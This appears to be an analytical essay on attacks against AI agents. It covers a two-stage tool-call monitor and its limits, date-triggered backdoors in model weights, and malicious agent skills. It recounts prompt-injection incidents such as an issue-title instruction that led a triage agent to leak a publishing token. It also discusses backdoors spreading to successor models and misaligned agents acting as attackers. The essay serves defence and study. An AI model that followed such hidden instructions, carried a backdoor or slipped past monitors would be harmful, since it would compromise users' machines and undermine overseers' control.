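The monitor in *SilentCall* inspects an agent's tool calls in two steps. A small classifier rates every call in about four milliseconds. It passes the most suspicious calls to a larger language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies each one.

Across 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones, too many for daily use.

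The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because, as the team acknowledges, every malicious call was the same command in a different conversation. The classifier hadn't seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but we don't know how well the monitor would detect a variety of attacks.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.73% could be a nuisance. If an agent makes 300 legitimate calls a day (an invented figure), its user gets about five false alarms. A company with 100 such agents gets over 500 a day, and staff who review that many will probably start approving the flagged calls without much thought. A stronger judge reduced the rate to 0.67%, but it added an average of two seconds to each call and required an outside company's service.

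The monitor works regardless of why the agent made the call, so it could work equally well against a backdoor, a poisoned chat template or a malicious instruction on a web page. But it can't detect malware that runs outside the agent. It would also have trouble with a coding model that writes slightly insecure functions, because the user asked for functions.

Defenders can also test a model before they use it. *SilentCall* ran its models without the trigger at a setting that makes their output unusually random. The poisoned models made the malicious call 2% to 4% of the time, while the clean model never made it in 12,000 trials. But the researchers knew which command to look for, and an ordinary user wouldn't.

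Syros and colleagues recommend running agents in sandboxes, which separate them from the rest of the computer, and giving them only the access they need. This protects users even if the monitor fails, since an agent with no access to credentials can't leak them.

### The 1,000 downloads again

In the earlier example of a thief with 1,000 downloads, a malicious loader claimed 100 victims and a backdoor in the weights claimed five, mainly because only 2% of users connected the model to tools. Suppose that share rises to 40% and the other figures stay the same, so half of these users meet the trigger and half of the malicious calls go through:

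1,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 100

The backdoor now claims as many victims as the loader, though the 40% is as invented as the 2% was.

The result is also sensitive to the share of malicious calls that a monitor or a user blocks.

| Share of calls blocked | Backdoor victims if 2% connect tools | Backdoor victims if 40% connect tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 200 |
| 50% | 5 | 100 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 50 |
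| 90% | 1 | 20 |
| 97.5% | 0.25 | 5 |

Defenders would have to block 97.5% of the calls to bring the number of victims back down to five.

The table assumes one malicious call per user, but a backdoor with a date as its trigger tries again with every request. If a monitor blocks 90% of calls and each call has an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

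1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Of the 200 users who meet the trigger, about 130 would then become victims. If they all removed the model at the first alarm, only the 20 whose first call got through would become victims. So a monitor's value depends heavily on whether people act on its alarms. In practice the calls wouldn't be independent, because a monitor that misses a command once will probably miss the same command again.

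The loader's other advantage, access to everything on the victim's computer, also matters less with agents, because a backdoored agent with command-line access can download ordinary malware and take just as much.

This calculation assumes the loader still runs for 20% of users, but agents could raise that share too. Many people won't run an unfamiliar script by hand, but may ask an agent to set up the model and let it follow the instructions on the model's page. If the loader ran for 50% of users, and security software still stopped half of those attempts, the thief would have 250 victims.

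### Malicious skills

Attackers have already exploited agents without altering any weights. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is the public registry for its skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, for a task such as editing presentations.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By mid-February, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a separate count of at least 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The counts may differ because the teams scanned at different times and defined "malicious" differently.

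*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent figure for malicious skills. It collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub, ran suspicious ones and checked them by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious, or about one in 106. By comparison, the Malspark scan found poisoned chat templates in about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories.

Other published counts are much higher. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) cites the security company Snyk as finding that roughly 20% of skills are malicious. Zhao and colleagues report that Snyk confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of 3,984 skills, or about 2%. As with flagged models on Hugging Face, a skill with a security flaw isn't necessarily malicious.

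*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% had instructions telling the user or agent to first install another program, which was the malware. The paper calls most of this familiar supply chain abuse in a new setting. Koi identified the malware for Macs as a password stealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

An agent makes the old trick easier. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that a malicious skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts without exploiting a software flaw. The Next Web adds that nobody has to click anything if the agent selects the skill itself, though some of the malicious skills did depend on a person pasting in a command.

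A skill can also hide an attack by splitting it between its instructions and its code. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation-editing skill that told the agent to finish by running a "backup" script, which sent the user's file to an outside server. The instruction looked routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files.

A flaw in the agent program can make even this effort unnecessary. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that researchers disclosed in September. These programs let users lock a plugin to a reviewed version, but never checked that the code they received matched that version. An attacker could therefore run code on the user's machine without any action by the user. Locking the version is a standard precaution against tampered models, but it gave no protection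 here.

### Instructions hidden in what agents read

An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to get anything installed. They can hide an instruction in a web page, an email or a code repository. This works because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text.

The clearest damage so far came through Cline, an AI coding tool. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, someone obtained a token for publishing Cline and released a tampered version on 17 February 2026, which stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account in which the attacker got the token by putting an instruction in the title of a bug report, which the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports then followed. The tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times and installed OpenClaw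 without the users' consent.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a second case. In October, the company Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder with instructions for coding agents to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't work out how the file got there.

Legitimate companies have used prompt injection too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been using prompts to ask agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company said this was a measure against abuse and that it would stop.

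Hidden instructions are fairly rare on the open web, and most aren't attacks on users. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,300 instances. In the main web sample, about one page in 124,000 had one. Site owners had added most of them, often to detect AI systems or keep them away from the site's content. Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

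These instructions also usually fail. When Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests on 13 models, the models followed them at most 8% of the time. That rate was for smaller models reading plain text, and it fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. More carefully written instructions would probably do better. Poisoned chat templates worked on agents up to 69% of the time in Fogel and colleagues' tests, but a template can put its instruction in a more authoritative position than a web page can.

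Altered weights look far more reliable, with success rates above 90%. But hidden instructions can reach any agent that reads the page, including one with an untouched model from a trusted publisher, whereas the backdoor works only in copies of the altered model. Suppose an attacker can put a short text in front of many coding agents, and has to choose between an instruction that works 8% of the time and a trigger that works 96.2% of the time. The trigger wins only if the share of agents running the altered model is above

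0.08 / 0.962 = 8.3%

If the instruction works only 1% of the time, the altered model still needs a share of about 1%. An unknown uploader is unlikely to reach either figure among agents in general. But within one company that has adopted the altered model, the share could be 100%, so the backdoor suits an attacker with a particular target.

### Lower costs for the attacker

*TrojanMaxxing* and the ARTEX campaign showed that attackers can put agents to work as well as target them. Google expects more hidden instructions on the web because attackers have begun to automate their work and agents have become more valuable targets.

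Agents save attackers the most work where the attack used to be difficult. Malicious skills were already easy to publish. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that doing so on ClawHub required a single file and an account more than a week old. Agents can write skills faster, but they can't make the attack much easier, so they save more work in tampering with weights.

Agents could also help get a tampered model adopted by writing convincing descriptions and running many accounts. The same methods would promote a malicious skill just as well, and the skill would work with whichever model the victim already had.

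### Models that help build their successors

Syros and colleagues trained their models on examples produced by a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, and the conversations used in *SilentCall* also came from language models. If someone has tampered with an older model used to generate training data, its hidden behaviour might pass to the newer model by several routes.

The most direct way for a backdoor to reach a newer model is for its developers to start from the older model's weights. *Kerkoporta* provides mildly worrying evidence on this. Its second stage of training rewarded only good work on ordinary tasks, yet attack success rose slightly in the smaller model, from 94.8% to 96.2%, and barely changed in the larger one. But this stage lasted only 12 to 22 steps and was run by the people who had planted the backdoor. A laboratory's own training would be much longer and might weaken the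 backdoor more.

A backdoor could also pass to a new model through training data, and the figures in *SilentCall* give a rough idea of how easily. If a laboratory used the poisoned agent to write example conversations without the trigger, at most 0.6% of them would contain the malicious call. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so the agent would have to write about 125,000 conversations to reach that number. A model trained on them might then learn to make the call occasionally and at random, which testers could notice.

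But if the conversations carry a 2026 date, nearly all contain the call, and fewer than 800 would be enough to reach the threshold. A laboratory could supply this trigger by accident, just by using the current date. It would also have a good chance of catching the problem, because the same strange upload would appear hundreds of times in the data. Neither team trained a successor this way, so the calculation is only an extrapolation from a model with 4 billion weights.

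A tampered agent might also interfere with a laboratory's code while working on it. A backdoor that runs one fixed command would be hard to use for planting a useful backdoor in the next model, because the attacker can't predict how the laboratory will build that model. It could more easily give the attacker access to the laboratory's systems, and the attacker could then alter the new model directly. A secretly loyal model might be able to tamper with the new model without the attacker's help. Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers, so there might be no human behind the tampering.

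Chu warns that a compromised agent can also spread the problem by passing malicious instructions to other agents that trust it. Chu lists this among "production incidents" but describes only what could happen, without naming a case.

Tampering would be much harder to fix if the tampered model passed its backdoor on to its replacement. The damage would continue, and the laboratory would have to examine every model it built with the tampered one's help. It can limit that work by recording which model wrote each part of the training data and code. Having a model from another developer check the data would also help, provided that model and the tampered one don't share an ancestor.
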